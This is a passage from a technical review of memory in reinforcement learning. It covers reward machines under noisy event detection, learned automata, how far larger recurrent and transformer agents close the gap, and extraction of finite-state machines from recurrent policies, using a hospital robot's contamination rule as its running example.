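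IBU also cannot use later evidence about an earlier event. Suppose a clean robot brushes against a trolley that has a 50% chance of being contaminated, then sees a label showing that the trolley was sterile. The probability that the robot is contaminated should fall to zero. But IBU updates its probabilities using only the current step's events, and the machine has no event for "the earlier contact was harmless". Li and colleagues prove that, in partially observable environments, neither Naive nor IBU can always produce the correct probabilities, even with an ideal detector. TDM can produce them because it predicts them directly.

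### How the estimators failed

Li and colleagues tested the estimators in four simulated domains. In the first, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. In the second, a car must fetch a package and return home without running a red light. Its only camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. In the third, a cleaning robot must finish three kitchen chores, each with a one-in-three chance of already being done, and it cannot see which are done until it enters the kitchen.

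| Domain | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite nearby and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs in several places |
| Traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | stays outside | enters and does the chores |

The car reversed through red lights because the chance of red was usually below 50 percent, and Naive rounded this down to "no violation" every time. In the kitchen task, IBU made the mistake described above for the empty station. It counted each step outside the kitchen as a new one-in-three chance that a chore was done, so after ten steps it put the chance for each chore at 98 percent. Naive succeeded there partly by luck, because it rounded the same one-in-three chance down to "not done", which sent the robot into the kitchen.

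In the fourth domain, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three estimators led to effective policies, although only TDM estimated the state accurately when the car moved at random. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which a touch begins to count, and the trained car could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. So an agent can sometimes learn to avoid the situations in which its detector fails.

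TDM performed about as well as an agent that received the true events. Recurrent PPO, which had to learn its memory from rewards alone, made little progress in the three domains where Li and colleagues tested it. The TDM estimator was also a recurrent network, but Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 episodes per domain, labelled with the correct events and automaton states. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much these labels help, and does not show that automata work better than recurrent networks.

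The training settings widened the gap. Li and colleagues truncated backpropagation through time to four steps. Four steps can be enough for a network trained with the correct automaton state as a label at every step, because it only has to learn how one state leads to the next. But Recurrent PPO had to learn from rewards that often came much later than four steps after the relevant event. A recurrent policy trained on longer sequences might have done better.

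TDM's need for labels also limits its use. A new machine needs new labels, and transitions that are rare in the data may remain hard to predict.

### Learning the automaton despite noisy events

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* drops the assumption that the agent knows the reward machine. Its method, Prob-IRM, uses each sensor's known error rates and Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an event occurred. Even good sensors can leave much doubt about rare events. In a grid with coffee machines in 2 of 108 cells, a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time both when coffee is present and when it is absent gives only a 65 percent chance that a detection is real.

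Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to draw ten possible event sequences from each recorded episode. A logic-based search then looks for a short machine that correctly classifies most of the sequences as successes, failures or unfinished episodes. The search can ignore a sequence for a penalty, so the machine does not have to fit every sensor error. While acting, the agent tracks the machine's state with IBU. When the final probabilities disagree too much with the known outcomes of recent episodes, the method searches for a new machine.

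The three tasks in the office grid described earlier were to deliver coffee, to deliver both coffee and mail, and to visit four places in order. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a hand-written machine, except on the four-place task when detections were 80 percent reliable. A method that learned machines without allowing for noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

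Recurrent PPO never solved the office tasks consistently, even with perfect sensors, so noise cannot explain its failure. In water world, it solved a three-colour task slowly but made no progress on a four-colour one. Its LSTM had only 32 units, the largest size tested. The machine-based agents also received shaping rewards, although Prob-IRM reached a similar final score on the coffee task without them. As in the cookie study, a larger, better-tuned recurrent network might have done better.

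Prob-IRM also performed worse on long tasks. When detections were 80 percent reliable, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. If each detection is right with probability 0.8, three in a row are all right 51 percent of the time, and five in a row 33 percent. As tasks get longer, fewer successful episodes therefore show the correct sequence.

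When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. False detections gradually raised the probability that the hand-written machine had reached its end state, and the episode stopped once that probability passed 50 percent. The learned machine happened to have transitions that slowed this increase. Even a correct automaton can therefore be a poor choice when its detector is unreliable.

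Verginis and colleagues (2024) also try to improve the detector. Their method rounds uncertain events to true or false, updates its estimate of the labelling function, and restarts learning when the estimate changes a lot. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the updates rely on repeated visits to the same state, which makes the method hard to use with continuous positions.

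### The smallest machine that explains the rewards

If the detector is reliable but nobody has written the automaton, the learner can look for the smallest automaton that reproduces every recorded reward. The learner starts with a guess and trains a policy using it. When a reward contradicts the guess, the learner adds that episode to its data and searches again.

Suppose the learner first guesses a one-state machine that always gives a reward of 0. An episode with events d, w earns 1, so the learner changes the reward for w to 1. Then the robot enters the ward without decontaminating and earns 0. One state cannot account for both episodes, so the learner adds a second, which the machine enters after d. If the robot has never touched a contaminated object between the station and the ward, the learner has no data on how c affects the reward. A search that prefers fewer transitions will leave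 c out, and the robot will count as permanently clean after its first decontamination. The learner can discover the mistake only when a robot enters the ward contaminated after d, c and earns 0, so it cannot discover it after deployment if nobody supplies rewards then.

A learned reward machine can also omit part of the task if the environment always enforces that part. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office that the agent can enter only after visiting the coffee machine. No recorded episode shows the agent reaching the office without coffee, so the smallest reward machine that fits the episodes rewards reaching the office and leaves out coffee. If someone later opens another way into the office, the reward machine will wrongly reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

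A machine that predicts rewards may omit what the policy needs to remember. The cookie study found this problem, and *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) addresses it. In the paper's example, an agent must find a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine records only whether the agent has reached the toilet, so in the corridor the agent cannot tell whether it has the key and can open the door.

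Their solution adds a transition machine, which reads the same events but predicts the next observation instead of the reward. In the example, it records whether the agent has the key. The policy receives the current observation and the states of both machines. The learner infers each machine separately, using an algorithm that builds automata directly from recorded sequences. Wu and colleagues report that this was up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods. But they assume that each action has only one possible outcome in each state, which would not hold for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

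### Learning what the events mean

Sometimes the automaton is known but the event detector is missing. The neural reward machine of Umili and colleagues learns the detector from rewards. A neural network reads the raw observation and gives a probability pₜ(j) to each event j. A matrix Tⱼ lists where event j takes each automaton state, and a row vector qₜ holds the probabilities of the automaton states. The update is

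qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ(j) qₜ₋₁Tⱼ,

and multiplying qₜ by a reward matrix gives the predicted reward.

Suppose a robot is certainly contaminated, and the network gives its next observation an 80 percent chance of d and a 20 percent chance of no event. The new probabilities are 0.8 for clean and 0.2 for contaminated. If the robot then enters the ward and earns 0, the predicted reward was too high. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, backpropagation can adjust the network that detected d. The update has the same form as IBU, so it can also count repeated evidence more than once.

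A network can predict every reward correctly and still mislabel events. In one task from Umili and colleagues, an agent has to visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. If the network swaps the labels for the pickaxe and the door, its reward predictions are still correct. The mistake is harmless until someone reuses the detector for a task in which the order matters. Umili and colleagues call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. Their algorithm lists the shortcuts that would remain even with every possible observation, so a designer can find out in advance which events can't be distinguished using rewards.

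Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the automaton at the same time as the detector by making the entries of the automaton's transition and reward matrices trainable. As a temperature setting falls towards zero, the resulting probabilities sharpen until each event leads almost certainly to a single next state. At higher temperatures, the machine is close to the linear recurrent networks described earlier, with an input-dependent matrix multiplying the memory. The main difference is that the memory must be a list of probabilities.

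They compared this design with recurrent networks on tasks in a small grid, where the agent saw either its coordinates or an image. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, A2C, with five runs per task. The learned machines generally earned more reward during training, with the largest advantage when the agent had to avoid certain items throughout the episode. Dewidar and Umili suggest that immediate penalties for touching those items gave the machine frequent, clear feedback. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of five made little difference, so a designer may not need to guess this number accurately. But they gave the machine the true number of event types, five, and did not test a wrong number.

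### Writing conditions on the raw state

Krug and Neider replace the labelling function with formulas, which are conditions on the numbers in the environment state. For the hospital robot, the transition from contaminated to clean could have the condition "x is between 2 and 4 and y is at least 8", which describes the station's location. Every input must lead to exactly one next state, so the conditions for different next states must not overlap, and together they must cover all inputs.

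With such a machine, their learner makes the same updates for every automaton state as in counterfactual experience. If nobody has written the machine, a second learner infers it from episodes that contradict its current guess. This second learner needs either a list of possible conditions or templates for them.

This makes it easier to use standard environments, which output states and rewards but no events. But event detection can still fail. If the station moves and nobody updates the coordinates, the robot will again have the wrong memory. The method also suits positions and distances much better than camera images, because a simple numerical condition on pixels is unlikely to identify a used trolley.

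### Asking a language model

A designer can also ask a language model to write the automaton from a plain-language description such as "never enter the ward while contaminated", as *RM-VLM* does. The description may leave out details the automaton needs, such as whether the robot starts clean. The model may also use an event that no sensor can detect. The output can be a valid automaton for the wrong task, so someone should check it on short histories such as d, c, w before training.

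Language models that accept images can also help detect events. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o pictures from the traffic-light domain and asked for the colour of the cell containing the car, without training it for the task. For the Naive and IBU estimators, GPT-4o was nearly as effective as a detector trained on correct labels. The researchers measured how well the estimators predicted the automaton state in 100 recorded episodes, but did not train a policy with GPT-4o as the detector. The test also used simple drawings, which are much easier to read than images from a hospital camera.

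The table lists what each approach still requires and its proven guarantees. The guarantee for the smallest consistent machine comes from a method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021), which Prob-IRM builds on.

| Approach | What someone must supply | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest consistent machine | correct event detector, rewards without noise | finds the target machine after finitely many steps |
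| Prob-IRM | event probabilities, certain outcome of each episode, maximum number of states | none, and it can switch between two wrong machines for ever |
| Reward and transition machines | event detector, environment without randomness | finds the smallest correct machines under certain conditions |
| Neural reward machine | automaton | none that events keep their intended meaning |
| Fully learnable version | numbers of event types and automaton states | none that the automaton is correct |
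| Symbolic machine, written by hand | states, transitions and conditions | tabular learning converges to an optimal policy |
| Symbolic machine, learned | possible conditions or templates | agrees with the episodes that contradicted earlier guesses |
| Machine written by a language model | task description, event detector | none without a separate check |

### Random rewards

An ordinary reward machine gives one fixed reward for each combination of automaton state and events. Suppose a delivery pays between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on how busy the ward is. Two episodes with the same events d, w might earn 0.95 and 1.04, and no ordinary machine can reproduce both. If the episodes differ in some irrelevant way, such as an extra decontamination, the learner might add states to explain the different rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward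 Machines* that noisy rewards can make a learned machine grow enormously in this way.

A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Two such machines lead to the same optimal policies if their average rewards agree after every sequence of events, so the learner only has to find the averages. It accepts a machine when every recorded reward lies within a known distance ε of the predicted average. In the delivery example, the average is 1 and ε is 0.1.

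The learner must also be able to tell different rewards apart. If a second kind of delivery gave rewards between 0.9 and 1.0, they would average 0.95, but each could also have come from the first kind. Corazza and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur, and under their assumptions the method converges to an optimal policy in the limit. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore the noise and a simpler method that averages the noise out.

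### Counting and nesting

Even with perfect event detection, a finite automaton cannot enforce the rule that, before entry, the robot must have decontaminated at least as often as it has touched contaminated objects. A machine with a counter can add 1 for each decontamination (d), subtract 1 for each contaminated contact (c), and allow entry when the total is zero or more. The environment state and the total together are Markovian, but the total has no upper or lower limit.

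If an episode lasts at most 100 steps, the total stays between −100 and 100, and a finite machine with 201 working states is enough. In a building with 400 positions, this gives 80,400 pairs of position and machine state. Doubling the episode length nearly doubles the number of pairs. Counterfactual experience would have to recompute each step either for all 201 totals or only for those near the real one, as *About Time* does with clock values.

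Nested objectives need a stack, a list that the machine can change only by adding or removing an item at the top. Suppose the robot must close doors in the reverse of the order in which it opened them. It adds each door to the stack on opening it, and may close only the door on top. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with such a stack. If doors come in five types and the robot can have ten open at once, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible stacks of ten doors. A pushdown automaton describes the rule briefly, but the policy still has to learn how to act with many different stacks.

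The linear recurrence with Λ = 1 is a very simple learned memory with the right structure for counting. It could not store whether the robot was clean, but it computes exactly the total this objective requires if its inputs are 1 for d and −1 for c.

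## Does scale make hand-written memory unnecessary?

Most of the recurrent agents described so far were small. The LSTMs in the cookie study, for example, had at most 512 units. A much larger network with much more training might learn the hospital robot's rule so well that nobody would need to write the automaton.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a general reason to expect scale to make hand-written memory unnecessary. Sutton finds the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes the system by using far more computation. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation becoming much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

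Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Most computer-chess researchers had relied on human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same change came to Go 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks, which keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution. Sutton concludes that designers should build in methods that can discover things rather than what people have already discovered.

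Sutton's essay does not discuss memory, but its argument is easy to apply to it. A reward machine encodes what a designer has discovered about which past events matter, while an LSTM or an attention layer is a general method for finding out. On this view, agents with automata should learn faster at first, but larger agents with learned memory should later catch up, then pull ahead wherever the designer's states leave out something useful. Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help early on, so the data savings in the cookie study are not evidence against his argument.

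### Large recurrent agents

The best-known example of training a recurrent memory at large scale is OpenAI Five, which Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 20,000 steps. Each of the five players was a copy of one network with about 159 million parameters, 84 percent of them in a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units. Training took ten months and roughly 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

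In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then played 7,257 games against the public and lost 42.

OpenAI Five's training backpropagated through only 16 steps at a time, which *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) converts to 2.1 seconds of game time. Its value estimates included rewards much further ahead. When Berner and colleagues resumed training with longer reward horizons, the agent kept improving up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. So short training segments did not prevent good long-term play in this game.

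It's harder to say how much of this success came from memory. The network received about 16,000 numbers at every step, covering nearly everything a human player could look up at that moment. Berner and colleagues also write that they settled many details of the policy without full ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). Some knowledge also stayed hand-written. For example, scripts decided the order in which players bought items, although the team believed the agent could eventually do better without them.

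AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached a similar level in the same year. An early version combined a deep LSTM with a transformer that processed the list of units (DeepMind, 2019). The final agent ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its training also used statistics from human games to guide choices such as what to build first.

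### Transformers trained on many tasks

Later agents had to adapt to unfamiliar tasks as well as master a single game. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Objects in XLand can combine or disappear according to rules that are often hidden from the agent. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, so it can discover the rules on one attempt and use them on the next.

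The single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. On 30 hand-designed test tasks, it improved between attempts about as fast as human players did. A recurrent network of the same total size did much worse, but adding attention to it closed most of the gap.

AdA provides some of the clearest evidence that scale improves learned memory. The team varied the size of the transformer from 6 to 265 million parameters and its memory from 600 to 4,200 steps. Scores rose with both, especially when the agent had many attempts. Lengthening the memory helped even when it already exceeded the total length of the attempts. Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores, especially for the larger of two models. However, the team notes that the largest model is not always the best choice given how much computation it requires.

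*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) extended memory length with much smaller networks, each trained on one graphics processor. Its transformer learned from whole episodes at once. In the nine POPGym memory tasks that depend heavily on recall, the agent scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best earlier recurrent agent scored 0.19. It also solved the Passive T-Maze at 10,000 steps, the longest its hardware memory allowed. In the Active T-Maze, which also tests credit assignment, the transformer brought no significant improvement.

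The same software trained the agents in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Competitive Pokémon is a two-player battle game with hidden teams, and a battle can last more than 100 turns. At each turn, the transformer saw only the part of the opposing team that was in play, so it had to remember the Pokémon revealed earlier and guess what was still hidden. Models of up to 200 million parameters learned from 475,000 recorded human battles, then from games between copies of the agent. The best models reached the top 10 percent of active human players without search.

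By 2026, single policies were playing many different games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen as examples, but warns that doing well in one game does not guarantee transfer to an unfamiliar one. Language models are also taking on long tasks as agents. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks over 12 hours, varying the size of its context, the text that the model can attend to at once. With a million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 200,000, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The larger context helped even though both versions could keep notes and files outside the model, but the comparison does not show whether the model could have managed without these records.

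### What did the agents have to remember?

These results are good evidence that learned memory works on more than toy problems. But the hospital robot needs memory to obey a stated rule about its own history, and most of these agents needed it for other purposes.

| Agent and task | What earns the reward | What memory is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | winning, plus smaller signals such as gaining resources | the hidden map and the opponents' behaviour |
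| AdA, XLand | a condition on the current state | the hidden rules of the world |
| AMAGO, Passive T-Maze | reaching the correct goal | one cue from the first step |
| AMAGO, MazeRunner | reaching up to three places in order | the layout of the maze |
| Pokémon agent | winning the battle | the opponent's team and habits |

In XLand, the agent also receives a description of its goal, and the goal depends only on the current state. If AdA forgets which objects combine, it loses time and perhaps the reward, but it breaks no rule about past events. In Pokémon, forgetting one of the opponent's moves makes a loss more likely, but the agent can still win.

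The maze task is closer to the robot's problem. Whether arriving at a place counts depends on which places the agent has already visited, and a four-state automaton can track up to three visits. But Grigsby and colleagues note in their appendix that the agent receives the current status of the task at every step. The transformer therefore learned to remember the maze, while the environment kept track of progress on the task.

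Scale does not remove the robot's need for one bit of memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face the same observation in two environments that require incompatible actions. It proves that any policy close to optimal in both must have different memory contents in the two cases. A clean robot and a contaminated robot at the ward door are in this position. Either learned memory or a hand-written automaton can meet this requirement. The theorem applies only to policies that do well in both cases, so a policy with a high average return might still fail in the rarer one.

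### Would more training reveal and correct rare violations?

Average return is a poor measure of rare violations. If the robot enters the ward contaminated once in 1,000 deliveries, its average reward before discounting falls from 1 to 0.999. OpenAI Five's record of 42 losses in 7,257 games is outstanding for a video game. A robot that made 100 deliveries a day and violated its rule at the same rate would enter the ward contaminated about four times a week. (Opponents also abandoned 3,140 of the games that count as wins. Among the others, the agent lost about 1 percent.)

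A summary score can hide even large failures. Grigsby and colleagues compared their agent with a simpler version that collapsed during training in 9 of the 39 POPGym environments. The benchmark score is the highest average return an agent reached at any point, so a later collapse doesn't lower it. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) points out that returns also depend on settings, observation size and task difficulty, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of memory or to understand why an agent failed. The AdA team reports the 20th percentile of task scores as well as the median, which exposes weak performance on the harder tasks but doesn't count rare mistakes within a task.

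Training has the same weakness because it maximizes average return. Suppose the robot has learned a route on which it touches a contaminated object after decontamination only once in 100,000 episodes. If it always ignores such contacts, it loses at most 0.001 percent of its return. With γ = 0.99, one unnecessary step per delivery reduces the return by 1 percent, a thousand times as much. The learner therefore has a much stronger incentive to shorten the route than to remember the contact. A million episodes would contain about ten examples, and ten million about a hundred. More data helps, but slowly, and the examples become even rarer if the policy learns to avoid the objects.

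Even after very long training, AdA failed a test task that humans could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. The team points out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. This is one task, and the failure may have had little to do with memory, but it is consistent with the flip-flop experiments, in which adding rare sequences to the training data helped far more than enlarging the network.

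Training data need not contain rare cases at their natural frequency. AdA's training method automatically favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, and the agent did much better than when tasks were drawn at random. A simulator could likewise place contaminated trolleys on the robot's route in half of all episodes. This is probably the best way to make learned memory reliable in rare cases, but somebody has to know which cases to include, and the simulator has to be able to detect contamination.

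### Stating the goal without prescribing the method

In Sutton's chess and Go examples, computation replaced human advice about how to play, but the programs still used human-written rules that defined winning. The hospital robot's automaton has a similar role. It defines entering the ward contaminated as a failure, but doesn't specify routes, speed or how to hold a parcel. The policy can learn all of that with as much computation as the designer has available.

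There is also a practical reason to keep the automaton. If a program calculates the robot's rewards during training, it has to track contamination to score each entry as 1 or 0. Somebody has already written the memory, so hiding it from the policy saves no work. This argument is weaker if the program relies on information that only a simulator has, such as the exact position of every contaminated surface. It doesn't apply if people judge whole episodes by eye and nobody writes down a rule.

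An automaton can also contain advice about the solution, and Sutton's warning applies to that advice. The office experiments are a very small example: HRM's options gave it an early lead over CRM but left it with worse policies. A designer runs a similar risk by making a certain lift a required stage just to speed up learning. If the hospital later opens a shorter route, a robot that takes it will not get the reward.

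AMAGO contains both kinds of structure. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent received instructions of up to five goals, such as "make stone pickaxe". People had chosen the possible goals and written simple rules to check when the agent achieved one. Grigsby and colleagues used these checks to relabel past episodes with goals that the agent had reached by accident. With relabelling, the agent could collect stone on request in 99.5 percent of attempts, compared with none without it. It also learned to wake up on request 99.9 percent of the time, although that goal never appeared in the instructions it received while gathering data. The hand-written definition of success therefore helped a general learner a great deal, but the agent discovered no new skills when the researchers used the game's true order of skills to choose more helpful instructions.

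This defence of the automaton holds only if its events describe the goal correctly, and people have to choose those events too. The robot's event c fires when the gripper closes on a listed object. If a sleeve brushes against a bed or liquid splashes onto a wheel, no event occurs, and the policy can earn full reward while carrying contamination into the ward. Sutton argues that the world is too complex for simple, built-in ideas about objects and space, and a list of contaminated objects is one of those ideas. More computation doesn't correct the list, and it may make the problem worse, because a stronger learner is better at finding behaviour that satisfies the written rule but not its purpose.

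Berner and colleagues had to mix goals and advice in their reward. Winning was the real objective, but they used their familiarity with the game to add signals for events such as gathering resources. These signals were important for training and probably influenced the agent's style of play. Goals and advice are even harder to separate in a hospital, because "clean" has no definition as exact as that of checkmate.

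One response is to use a large network for perception and an explicit automaton for memory. The network can learn to recognise contamination from images, and a two-state automaton can remember the result. A language model can also draft the automaton. This removes much of the manual work, but the automaton still has to receive every fact that matters.

### Experiments that could decide the matter

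A direct test would measure the violation rate as networks and training data grow while task length stays fixed, since longer episodes offer more chances for violations. At each size, the same network would train once with the automaton state as an extra input and once without it. Both versions should receive the same observations, event signals and amount of computation.

The test should count violations per opportunity. For the hospital robot, an opportunity is an episode in which contamination follows decontamination, and testers should create many of these on purpose. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent opportunities without a violation. Testers should also vary the total amount of training data separately from the share that contains recontamination, because a tenfold increase in ordinary episodes may help less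 than a few thousand episodes with recontamination.

How fast violations fall as the network grows matters as much as whether they fall. Suppose a network violates the rule once in 100 opportunities and the target is 1 in 100,000. If each tenfold increase in size cuts violations by a factor of ten, three increases are enough. If each only halves them, the network needs ten increases, which would make it ten billion times as large. A curve that flattened above the target would be strong evidence for keeping the automaton. But if both versions levelled off at the same violation rate because of errors in the event detector, the automaton would add nothing to reliability on that task.

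The robot should also face hazards that are missing from the event list but visible to its camera, such as a wet patch on the floor. The simulator would separately record true contamination and score both versions against that record. Training on the written rule doesn't reward either policy for avoiding unlisted hazards, so some runs should base rewards on the true record instead. If the larger networks then violated the rule less often without the automaton state than with it, the hand-written memory would be limiting their performance, as Sutton's argument predicts.

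## Can a person read what the policy remembers?

An engineer can count violations to learn how often the robot enters the ward contaminated, but the count doesn't show whether the robot's memory no longer recorded the contamination, or still recorded it and the robot entered anyway. These faults need different repairs, so the engineer has to look at the memory itself.

### What the automaton state shows

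A program with explicit memory can print the automaton state at every step. Suppose the log of a failed delivery contains these entries.

| Step | Event | State afterwards | What would change the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | contaminated | d (to clean), w (to violated) |
| 41 | d | clean | c (to contaminated), w (to delivered) |
| 58 | c | contaminated | d (to clean), w (to violated) |
| 73 | w | violated | nothing, the episode is over |

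The log shows the current state, the event that caused it and the events that would change it. This reading is exact because the robot runs the same table the engineer reads.

The engineer cannot tell from the log why the robot entered at step 73. The policy network received "contaminated" as an input and still selected the action of entering. The robot may have rarely visited this door in training, or the network may ignore the automaton state altogether. To test the second possibility, the engineer can keep the position and camera image fixed, change only the automaton state, and compare the action probabilities. If the probability of entering is 0.98 for "clean" and 0.02 for "contaminated", the network uses the state at this door, whereas if it is 0.98 for both, the network ignores the state there. The engineer needs to repeat the test at other doors, because a network can use the state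 in one place and ignore it in another.

The log doesn't show missed detections either, such as the trolley contact described earlier. The engineer would need video or another sensor to find them.

Some designs make more of the policy readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes state-machine policies, in which each memory state has its own rule for choosing actions, and calls them easy to interpret and modify.

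### Turning a recurrent network into a table

A recurrent network is technically a finite-state machine too, as *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes, because a computer stores its numbers with finite precision. But an LSTM layer with 256 cells carries 512 numbers. At 32 bits each, they have 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible combinations, so a readable description has to be far smaller.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus introduced quantised bottleneck insertion in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). The method uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from the code.

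1. Train a recurrent policy in the usual way.
2. Run it, and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation.
3. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features, allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1 in the codes.
4. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a code.
5. If the score drops, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
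6. Run the new network and record which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code.
7. Merge memory codes with a standard algorithm for making automata smaller.

The result is a Moore machine, an automaton in which each state is labelled with an action. Koul and colleagues checked the method on networks trained to recognise seven small regular languages, for which the smallest automata are known. It recovered six of these automata exactly. One of the six accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For this language, the method produced a machine with 115 states and 96 percent accuracy when the codes had 8 entries, and the correct four-state machine when they had 16.

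They then applied the method to six Atari games. The table gives the results for memory codes of 64 entries and observation codes of 100.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 | 33 |
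| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 |

The small machines revealed patterns that were hard to see by watching the games. In Pong, each observation led to the same action in every state, so the machine did not use memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the machines' actions did not depend on the screen. The Freeway machine always moved up, and the Bowling machine played an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop.

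In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The extracted machine didn't press it, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders to rare parts of the games, which the autoencoders reconstructed poorly.

### What merging hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the smallest machines were difficult to understand. Merging states preserves a machine's actions but can combine situations that look unrelated to a person. In Pong, for example, four quite different screens all led to one state.

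They therefore kept the unmerged machine and simplified only its drawing. They drew each long, unbranched chain of states as a single arrow, which left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They then removed branches one at a time and kept each removal if the score held up.

In Pong, the policy chose between loops at one decision point based on tiny differences in the ball's position, which came from slightly different starting points in odd and even rounds. Removing the choice left a fixed sequence of actions that still scored 21. In all seven Atari games studied, every decision point could likewise be removed without lowering the score.

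One analysis of Pong found a policy that needs no memory, and the other found a policy that needs no observations. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions that wins once will always win, and a policy can succeed either way. The incomplete transition table may also have contributed. In one of the Pong machines, only 2 of 384 states were decision points, so most of the 384 × 369 = 141,696 combinations of state and observation probably never occurred. The merging algorithm, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, was designed for incomplete tables and can fill the gaps in whatever way allows more merging, so a small machine may partly reflect what was missing from the recordings.

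Pruning also creates a new policy. The result shows that the Pong network did not need information about the ball at that point, although the original network responded to it.

The method gave clearer results on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole from random starting positions. Two decision points remained, and they depended mainly on the pole's velocity and angle. But 184 or 230 decision points remained for a lunar lander, depending on code length. In randomised versions of Atari games, the machines consisted largely of states that did not recur between episodes. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their method was at fault or the networks had stored many separate action sequences.

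### Extraction by queries

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) query a trained network rather than relying on recordings alone. They use Angluin's algorithm and answer its queries by checking whether the network accepts or rejects each sequence. The algorithm then requires a check that the automaton it has built matches the network on every sequence.

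Nobody can check every sequence, so the method also builds a rough map of the network's hidden states, starting with one region that contains them all. It explores the map and the proposed automaton in parallel. When the two give different answers for a sequence, the method uses the network's answer to determine which is wrong. If the automaton was wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample and the algorithm revises the automaton. If the map was wrong, the method splits one of its regions.

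This search can find errors that ordinary tests miss. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

Weiss and colleagues point out that even when the map and the automaton agree completely, the network may still differ from both. For networks with complicated behaviour, the automaton can grow beyond 30,000 states before the search ends. The method also needs a finite list of input symbols, so it would suit a robot network that reads d, c and w, but it could not directly submit every possible camera image to a network.

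### Probes

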